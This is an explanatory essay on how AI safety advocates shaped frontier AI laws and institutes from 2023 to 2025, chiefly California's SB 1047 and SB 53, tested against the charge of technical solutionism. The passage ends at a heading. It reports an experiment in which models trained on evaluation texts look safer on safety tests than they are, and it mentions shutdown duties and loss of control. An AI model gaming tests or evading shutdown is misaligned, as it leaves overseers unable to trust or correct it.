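# AI Safety Advocates and the Making of Frontier AI Laws and Institutes, 2023 to 2025

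## The charge of technical solutionism and how to test it on laws and agencies

Between 2023 and 2025, people in what is usually called the AI safety community, who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, helped create some of the first laws and public bodies for the most capable AI models. They worked on two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, joined new AI safety institutes in the British and American governments, and helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Critics accuse the AI safety community of technical solutionism, which means treating a problem as one that technology can solve, without asking whether the answer lies in institutions, in politics or in not building the technology.

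Laws and agencies are a good test of the charge of technical solutionism. Someone who believed only in technical fixes would have little reason to spend years on a bill, unless the bill were a way to make companies adopt those fixes. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out that possibility.

### Where the charge comes from

The version of the solutionism charge that critics of AI safety tend to cite began in research on fairness rather than catastrophic risk. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described five "traps" for computer scientists who treat fairness as a property of software rather than of courts, employers and other social systems. One of these, the solutionism trap, is the failure to see that the best solution to a problem "may not involve technology".

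Selbst and colleagues' running example is software that scores defendants awaiting trial by the risk that they will miss a court date. Its developer can guarantee that racial disparity stays below some figure at given cut-off scores. But a judge follows the score only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for what happens to the defendants. The developer can then model the judge as well, followed by the police and prosecutors who produce the data. Selbst and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but they object that anyone who starts from the software and works outwards never asks whether to build it. They add that more modelling will not help when people still disagree politically about what the goal means, or when the social system is too complex to model.

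In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) applied the traps to the field of AI safety. They found that researchers in the field took a largely technical approach to value alignment, the problem of matching an AI system's objective to what people want, and considered society only when human survival was at stake. They also slightly changed the definition of the solutionism trap, to the belief that technical solutions *alone* can solve complex social and political problems.

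The change matters when judging a law. Someone who lobbies for legislation has already conceded that engineers will not fix the problem unprompted, which partly answers Andrus and colleagues. But that person may never have considered leaving the technology unbuilt, and so may still be in the trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

From 2023 the criticism turned to policy. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, one that studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, addressed legislative proposals and the national safety institutes, and criticized rhetoric that treats safe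 AI as a purely technical matter.

Großmann (2026) makes the newest version of the charge in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, asking that alignment research complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them. The paper's targets include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation that wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Although that position includes the option of not building, Großmann objects that it still treats alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all. Critics therefore mean different things by solutionism, and whether any version of the charge is fair is the subject of a published dispute.

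### Who belongs to the AI safety community

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should greatly influence what people do now). Its members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and are connected through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

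AI safety's technical reputation has a basis. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from philosophers such as Nick Bostrom to a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That agenda set five problems, including how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward signal and how to keep it reliable in unfamiliar conditions. All five concern how systems behave rather than who controls them.

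Deciding who belongs to the community is harder, and people have a stake in the answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's boundaries influence whom policymakers treat as experts. They would include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They criticise limiting the field to catastrophes from future systems. They also criticise treating it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude governance proposals by safety researchers themselves, such as licences for models above a certain amount of training computation. Others want to keep the term narrow. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) quotes a complaint that the broad usage confuses human extinction with the diversity of generated pictures.

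*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 45 organisations, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff, doing non-technical AI safety work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Some members of the AI safety community have also taken up the critics' ideas. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which cites both Selbst and colleagues and Lazar and Nelson. Public funding makes it harder still to say who belongs to the community. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, so a civil servant who tests models may now do the community's work without sharing its history.

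The most workable definition of the AI safety community is the researchers, advocates, funders and organisations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The community has no membership list and no single view, so a claim about what it wanted from a law needs support from the positions of named people and groups.

### Frontier models, tests and company promises

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, a definition that is hard to apply in law. The safety commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than any then released, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among their examples. That comparison requires judgement and soon goes out of date. Later laws mostly use a compute threshold instead, applying to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations,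 which is 10^26 in California and 10^25 in the EU. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. It is only a rough measure of capability, because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation, and exceeding the threshold does not show that a model is dangerous.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as help to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testers may use a fixed set of questions or design a trial for one model. In red-teaming, they act as a malicious user. Finding no dangerous capability is less informative than finding one, because the testers may have missed something. At a Stanford meeting recorded in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face made the related point that evaluations give a signal about how to use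 a model but do not solve every problem they reveal. Großmann cites a more worrying experiment, in which researchers trained models further on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that familiarity with testing can make a model look safer than it is.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) listed tests of this kind first among eight promises. Seven companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), share information about dangers, and publish reports on new models. The promises would last until regulation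 on substantially the same issues came into force. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

A second round followed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies initially signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies that had not already published a safety framework agreed to do so. Each framework would state which dangers the company tests for, which results would trigger action and which safeguards it would then apply. It would also define the point at which a severe risk became "intolerable". The UK government announced that if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system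 at all".

That last promise at least allows for the possibility of not building, but the decision stays with the company. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the text, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company decides which risks are intolerable, and governments give input "as appropriate". *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects on democratic grounds that these frameworks come from internal design rather than public deliberation.

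The laws took the framework idea from these promises, along with a risk that Andrus and colleagues had seen in European data protection law. They wrote that it left some requirements vague, and that powerful companies filled the gaps with their own standards before the law could catch up. A statute that only made frameworks compulsory could also let companies set the standards.

### Means to safety, or vehicle for technology

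The charge can be tested by asking whether an institution performs functions that no technical measure can, or whether its job is to get tests and safeguards carried out. This is fairer than asking whether the safety community valued institutions as ends in themselves, a test that hardly any regulation would pass. Food inspectorates, for example, exist to prevent poisoning, and people don't value them less for that.

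No technical measure can assign blame, compel disclosure, or decide how much risk is acceptable. A capability evaluation may supply evidence of what a developer knew, but a court has to decide whether the developer acted carelessly given that knowledge. A test cannot make a company hand over results it would rather withhold. Testers can report that a model makes a certain attack easier, but someone must still judge whether the public should bear that risk, ideally someone with the authority to decide on its behalf.

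An institution can therefore improve safety without being a vehicle for technology. Liability is the clearest case, because the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to be careful whether or not capability evaluations exist. A government laboratory that only ran evaluations would be entirely a vehicle for technology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, though, see accountability as aimed mainly at justice for people whom AI has harmed, and they think questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Someone devoted to safety in their sense might build useful institutions and leave those concerns to others.

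A law's provisions have to be sorted by what they demand, because every legal duty would count as institutional if being in a statute or being enforced by a regulator were enough. A provision is technical if a developer can satisfy it by doing something to or with a model. It is institutional if it changes who may decide or who is accountable to whom. It is mixed if it creates an institutional duty whose content is technical.

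A duty to be able to shut a model down, for example, is a technical measure, because the developer's engineers can meet it by building a switch that works, and nobody gains or loses any authority. A further clause letting a public official order the shutdown would be institutional, even though the official would use the same switch.

Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who report a danger to the authorities. It is institutional because it changes who may speak and to whom, and it works without a test. A narrow scope can make it less so. If the law protected only reports that the company had departed from its own safety framework, the protection would cover only what the company had chosen to put in that framework.

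A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety framework or the law, is a mixed measure. It changes the company's position, because the company lets an outsider in and answers its questions, but the auditor checks largely technical matters: whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the safeguards are in place. Mixed measures vary a good deal in how much they change who answers to whom. An audit changes this little if the company picks the auditor and alone receives the report, and much more if the auditor reports to a regulator with power to act.

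### Four questions for each case

The mixed category could include most of a modern AI law, so sorting alone will not decide much. Four further questions concern how the provisions work together. Their answers are evidence mainly about the design of a law or agency, and less about what its advocates wanted, because legislators, companies and officials also shape the final text.

1. What is binding? A duty binds if someone can impose a consequence for breaking it. Where the tests are compulsory and the accountability is a matter of encouragement, the institution looks like a vehicle for the tests. The motive may still have been innocent. A penalty needs a definite breach, and it is easier to define a missing test than a failure of accountability.

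2. Who holds discretion? Someone has to decide which risks are intolerable and when safeguards are good enough. If the company decides, the law lends public force to a private judgement; if a regulator or court decides, the institution is doing something that no test could do. Leaving the choice to companies need not betray indifference to public authority. Bengio and colleagues, in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), want governments to set the risk thresholds and employ outside auditors, yet they doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise for reliable technical evaluations, and so they put the burden of proof on developers.

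3. What did the advocates give up first? The order of concessions is the closest thing in the record to a ranking of priorities. If a regulator went early and the testing duties survived to the end, the critics have a point in their favour. But opponents choose what to attack, and sponsors sometimes surrender the thing they value most because the bill would otherwise die. The order is good evidence of motive only where the sponsors could have made a different concession and kept the bill alive. For an agency, the comparable evidence is what its leaders protected when money or political support ran short.

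4. What would remain useful if the tests proved unreliable? Suppose that evaluations regularly missed dangerous abilities. Whistleblower protection would keep its value, and so would a duty to report accidents, since accidents happen whatever the tests predicted. A compulsory safety framework would lose much of its value, and a testing laboratory would lose most of its purpose, apart from its staff's ability to advise ministers. This is the best of the four questions for judging design and probably the worst for judging motive. Advocates who trust the tests have no reason to plan for their failure, and a provision that would survive that failure may be in the law because a trade union or a single legislator asked for it.

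## California's SB 1047: a bill that lost its regulator and was then vetoed

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. The committee analyses, lobbying letters and successive drafts give an unusually full record of what each side wanted and what the bill's supporters gave up.

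### Where the bill came from

In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener announced SB 294, an "intent bill", which California legislators use to publish an idea and collect comments before they draft a full text. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, proposed that companies test their most advanced models for dangers and disclose how they would respond to warning signs. The plan included some kind of regulator from the start, a reviewing body that would assess the disclosures and carry out audits where necessary. Companies that took too few precautions would face strong liability. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The state would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

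Wiener's office had also consulted the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. Its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the outline because it would let California hold companies to clear policies for spotting dangerous capabilities early. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI.

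Three organisations sponsored the full bill. In California, a sponsor is usually an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it, while the legislator who introduces it is the author. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Another was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that teenagers founded to campaign on AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic power and does not come from the AI safety community.

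Accounts differ on how much of the text the Action Fund wrote. Brandon Gorrell, in a hostile article for the online magazine Pirate Wires, claims that the group wrote the bill in all but name. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, who described the group's contribution as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Calvin had an interest in playing down the group's role. But Gorrell's evidence is that Hendrycks explained the bill in detail online and testified for it, which shows that he knew the text well but doesn't prove that the group wrote it. Legislative committees wrote some of the most important provisions in later drafts, including the compulsory audits.

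Gorrell also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, because Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, whose safety tools might sell well under the bill. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the required audits. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million in company equity after the attacks. His description of the audits is more relevant to the charge of technical solutionism. He wrote that they would check whether a company had done what it said it had done, but would not judge whether its testing was good enough.

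The bill's backers wanted a statute partly because it would last. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, reported that they feared a new Trump administration would undo President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government. Wiener pointed out that any president can change an executive order. The backers' wish for durable rules shows that they did not expect companies to keep testing and reporting unless required to, but it does not show that they cared about anything beyond the tests.

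CalCompute was already in Wiener's 2023 outline, where his office traced it to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Calvin recalled that Wiener approached the three sponsors after publishing that outline. These dates cast doubt on the account in Astral Codex Ten, which credits the idea to Economic Security Project Action, an affiliate of Economic Security California Action, and supposes that somebody struck a deal to combine its wish list with the safety community's. Whoever thought of it first, the California group was the sponsor that campaigned on it. In *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the group put the cluster ahead of the safety rules and complained that a handful of corporations dominated the market. The safety community deserves little of the credit for CalCompute, the provision most directly concerned with who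 gets to build AI.

### What the June 2024 version required

The planned regulator had its widest powers in June 2024, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) amended the bill. The committee's analysis describes the bill in detail.

The duties applied to a "covered model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill targeted the next generation of models. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 the regulator could change the computing thresholds, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure.

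The bill covered "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included harm on that scale from a model acting autonomously, if the same act by a person would be a serious or violent felony, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

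Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to describe the tests supporting that assurance in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and give the state a copy of the protocol.

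Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and install reasonable safeguards. From 2028 the developer also needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited commercial or public use. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

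The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the training. It barred developers from punishing employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. In cases of harm or imminent danger, a court could also award damages and order the model to be shut down or deleted.

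A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency would review the yearly certifications, accredit auditors, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General on violations. It would also propose jury instructions and guidance on AI emergencies, and fund itself through fees. The committee had just given the Division control over the thresholds and the auditors. To check that power, it added a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify.

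The committee also removed a clause that could have kept some models from being built at all. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April required developers who could not rule out hazardous capabilities to refrain from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. Without that clause, a company could begin training and address the danger during training, although its protocol still had to give assurance that no unreasonably dangerous model would result. The June text also strengthened the matching clause on release, changing a duty to "refrain" into a plain prohibition. Selbst and colleagues, who described the solutionism trap, would probably see the removal of the training clause as a step towards that trap, although the bill still allowed the state to keep a finished model off the market.

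The table sorts the main provisions by what they required of people. The labels are an editorial judgement and do not come from the committee.

| June 2024 provision | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security, tests, safeguards and shutdown capability | Technical | Engineers can comply by working on the model and its hardware |
| Safety and security protocol | Mixed | The company commits itself to the state in writing, mostly about tests and safeguards |
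| Outside audits from 2028 | Mixed | An outsider inspects the company, mainly on technical matters |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Mixed | The company loses the final say, but the decision depends on a technical assessment |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Institutional | The company must tell the state about its failures |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Institutional | Operators must identify customers and open their records to the state |
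| Whistleblower protection | Institutional | Employees may take concerns to the Attorney General |
| Penalties, damages and court orders | Institutional | Courts decide who answers for a violation |
| Frontier Model Division and its board | Institutional | Public officials set thresholds and supervise auditors |
| CalCompute | Institutional | People outside the big companies gain access to computing power |

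The critics' description of institutions as vehicles for technical measures partly fits the June bill, even though more rows are institutional than technical. The penalties existed largely to make developers carry out the measures in the first four rows, and the Division would have spent much of its time on certificates and auditors that dealt with the same tests and safeguards.

It fits less well on discretion. A company would have first judged for itself whether a risk was unreasonable, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement and a court could have overruled it. No company had accepted this in the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024. Several provisions would also have remained useful if capability evaluations had proved unreliable, including the incident reports, the damages and the customer records, which help show who is training a large model.

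### The August amendments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shaped the next round of changes more than anyone else outside the Legislature. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written and listed the amendments it would need before supporting it.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could seek large penalties from a company for an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for officials to know what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own executives had spent months on a safety framework, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that each company publish a protocol and choose its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before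 a catastrophe only against a company that failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Under this plan, the Frontier Model Division would have had little left to do, and Anthropic asked legislators to abolish it. It also asked them to remove the customer checks and the perjury clause, protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements or breaches of a company's own protocol, and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. In its letter, Anthropic called the remaining provisions the bill's "safety core".

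Anthropic's proposal still relied on an institution, liability law, to make companies careful. In its letter, Anthropic argued that AI developers have a wider duty than the makers of most products. Courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, it wrote, but developers can train an AI system to refuse destructive requests, so they have a duty to investigate and prevent such misuse. However, liability applies after the deaths or the $500 million of damage, and it may not much deter a company that faces bankruptcy or doubts the danger.

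Wiener accepted many of the requests in amendments of 15 August. The Action Fund's counsel set them out in Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

- The Division disappeared. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the computing thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors, under a board that grew from five members to nine.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance".
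- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- The perjury clause went, as did the rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.
- Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, because there was no longer a Division to receive them.

The change to penalties was probably the most important, since a developer that skipped its tests would no longer have faced a fine for that alone. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the change significantly reduced the bill's protective power. It also said that the Attorney General could no longer sue until harm was imminent or had occurred, but this was an overstatement. Courts could still issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, and Anthropic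 continued to complain about that power after the amendments.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law and has centuries of precedent behind it. Brookings expected the switch from reasonable assurance to make the bill less rigorous but more legally certain. It partly blamed the change on misinformation. Opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use, but the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Lawmakers removed the perjury clause partly because of similar claims that programmers could go to prison for honest mistakes, although the clause applied only to deliberate falsehoods.

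The June text contained both the Division and the Board of Frontier Models, and the August amendments removed the Division. Some opponents denied that it had gone, and the newsletter From the New World said it had been renamed as the Board. That misreads the drafting history, but the complaint had some truth. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* noted that the board would still issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits. California lost a specialised office with its own fees, whose officials would have read every company's certification each year.

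### Whether the sponsors gave up what they valued least

Calvin wrote that the Division was removed because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The sponsors may therefore have seen a regulator mainly as a burden. Calvin also wrote that the reasonable-care standard clarified the bill's focus on "testing and risk mitigation", which is close to what critics say the safety community cares about.

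The changes to the shutdown provisions support the same suspicion. The June version of the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it expressly allowed a court to order a shutdown. The August version kept the requirement for developers but no longer listed shutdown or deletion among the remedies. A court might still have ordered a shutdown through an ordinary injunction, so the change may have had little practical effect.

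Other evidence counts against the suspicion. The August changes came as one package, so they don't show which provisions were conceded first, and they weakened the testing duties as well as removing the regulator. Developers could no longer be fined for untested models that caused no harm, and they no longer had to specify their tests before training began. The bill kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and most of the whistleblower protection, although Anthropic had asked legislators to delete or weaken all three. The changes also replaced the June text's guidance for auditors with binding rules and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings.

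Anthropic had promised to support the bill if it got every amendment it asked for. If advocates had wanted only the tests and protocols, they could have given up the remaining institutional measures in exchange for the full endorsement of a leading AI company. They did not, which suggests that they valued those measures too. This inference is tentative because Wiener and his staff had the final say, and the unions in the coalition may have cared about whistleblowers for their own reasons.

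Opponents also seem to have attacked other parts of the bill harder than the Division. Maginative reported that critics doubted it would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology. But the letters that the Assembly committee quoted from the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress focused on infeasible requirements, penalties, liability for other people's misuse and the advantage to large incumbents. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), written from the left, similarly concluded that the industry's main motive was to avoid liability for harm.

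Anthropic's letter implies the most likely explanation for why the sponsors gave up the agency. Once they had dropped fines for conduct that had not yet caused harm, they had less need for an office that defined good practice and checked companies against it every year. They treated the agency as one of several means of enforcement, and gave it up when they thought the others would be enough. That is a weaker commitment to public institutions than many critics would like, but people who thought technology was sufficient would have had no reason to keep the other means of enforcement.

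The concessions won only qualified support. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic still worried about the agency's power over auditors and about injunctions. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still opposed the bill, citing problems with its underlying construction.

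### The coalition and the votes

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Division had not been an obstacle in the Senate, which had approved the earlier version containing it 32 to 1. Some opposition came from Wiener's own party. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom in a letter that companies might leave California or withhold models there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, while Devon Mathis, a Republican member of the Assembly, spoke for it.

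The coalition supporting the bill grew considerably between June and September. The supporters registered in June included many AI safety groups, such as the laboratory Redwood Research and student societies at Harvard and MIT. The California branch of the service workers' union SEIU was one of the few large organisations from outside the field. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named as supporters five labour organisations, the National Organization for Women, more than 70 academics and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Elon Musk praised the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

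The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the most visible of the new allies. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom not to side with "a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The union's own letter seemed to be mainly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did not address, according to Astral Codex Ten, though a later open letter showed more interest in catastrophic risk. Supporters' motives are harder to infer from the bill's text because they backed the same provisions for quite different reasons.

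Both sides also claimed public support. Opponents published a poll that Astral Codex Ten complained was heavily slanted against the bill in its wording. Supporters then worked with opponents on a question that both considered fair, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. In their statement on the day of the veto, the sponsors put support at 77 per cent. The lower figure deserves more trust because both sides accepted the question, and it is still a large majority, though few respondents can have studied the subject.

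### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered models based on their cost and computing power, so it might create "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, and would apply strict standards to basic functions just because a large system performed them. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The same day, he announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Their report later influenced Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

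In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill. He did not complain of too much bureaucracy, so removing the Division had not addressed his stated objections.

Newsom's point about small models had a basis in the bill's text. The Assembly committee had thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm, and had therefore given the regulator power to lower the computing threshold. But it left the $100 million minimum fixed, so the bill's duties on developers would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. Supporters replied that the minimum was there to reassure start-ups and academics. Astral Codex Ten could not think of anyone who opposed the bill because it regulated too few small models, and doubted that Newsom intended to propose anything stricter.

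Newsom's point about use was weaker. Rules for hospitals or employers that deploy AI can address careless or unfair decisions, but they offer little protection against someone who wants to cause a disaster. Astral Codex Ten asked whether a terrorist group that adapted a published model would comply with California's regulations. If it would not, only the original developer could prevent the misuse, which was the bill's premise. The bill's duties also covered only critical harm, so they would hardly have affected the "basic functions" that worried him.

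In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed these objections while the bill could still be amended. He added that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the developers of a very powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Other supporters blamed money. Transformer titled its article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Astral Codex Ten pointed to the investor Ron Conway, a Newsom donor who had apparently lobbied against the bill, but neither publication established that donors decided the outcome.

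### An argument about allies

The defeat led some supporters to consider a broader campaign. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also dealt with the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics campaigners.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed SB 1047, advised safety advocates against allying with other critics of AI in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He expected such an alliance to produce rules for every use of AI, with an impact assessment or disclosure form each time a business tried something new. He also thought it would change the safety community, which he regarded as friendly to science and technology and sceptical of large state interventions in the economy. He noted that some of SB 1047's backers dismissed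 catastrophic risk altogether and simply disliked AI. Safety advocates who joined them would become the "anti-AI" movement that their opponents accused them of being.

Critics of solutionism could accept much of Ball's description but draw the opposite lesson. If the community is wary of the state and keeps its distance from unions, it may overlook questions about jobs and power that organised workers would raise. Astral Codex Ten was more open to the alliance than Ball. Its author was surprised by sympathetic coverage in socialist magazines, and thought the fight had persuaded some on the left that people worried about AI catastrophe would stand up to large technology companies.

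Ball, a friendly opponent of SB 1047, proposed breaking it into smaller bills and suggested audits, whistleblower protection and transparency as possible subjects. He was looking for the parts most likely to win agreement, and even he chose measures that would change what companies owed to outsiders and to their own employees. Wiener took up two of the three in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed the resulting bill, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description was harsh, since Anthropic itself had said in August 2024 that SB 1047 left the details of each protocol to the company.

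## California's SB 53: disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, report certain incidents to the state, and let some employees raise safety concerns without punishment. It does not include SB 1047's central requirement, that developers prevent a catastrophe.

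### The governor's working group and a bill that grew

The experts Newsom called in after the veto formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. None of the three ran an organisation devoted to catastrophic AI risk. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

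The report's principle was "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical knowledge about their models, so the state would trust them to design their own precautions, and outsiders would have ways to check their claims. The group did not endorse a particular bill, but it reported that, in the three months since its draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and that developers could lose control of their models.

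Wiener already had a small bill before the Legislature. He had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with two parts of SB 1047, the CalCompute public computing cluster and whistleblower protections, neither of which required anyone to test a model. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0.

In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill so that it would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the change as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. The timing helped, since the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a federal budget bill.

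A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more of the working group's advice. Its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed capability thresholds, reports of imminent threats within 24 hours, and yearly outside audits of whether each company followed its own protocol. The audits would not start until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop. The committee also wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut down their models, an ability SB 1047 would have required.

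### Who backed it

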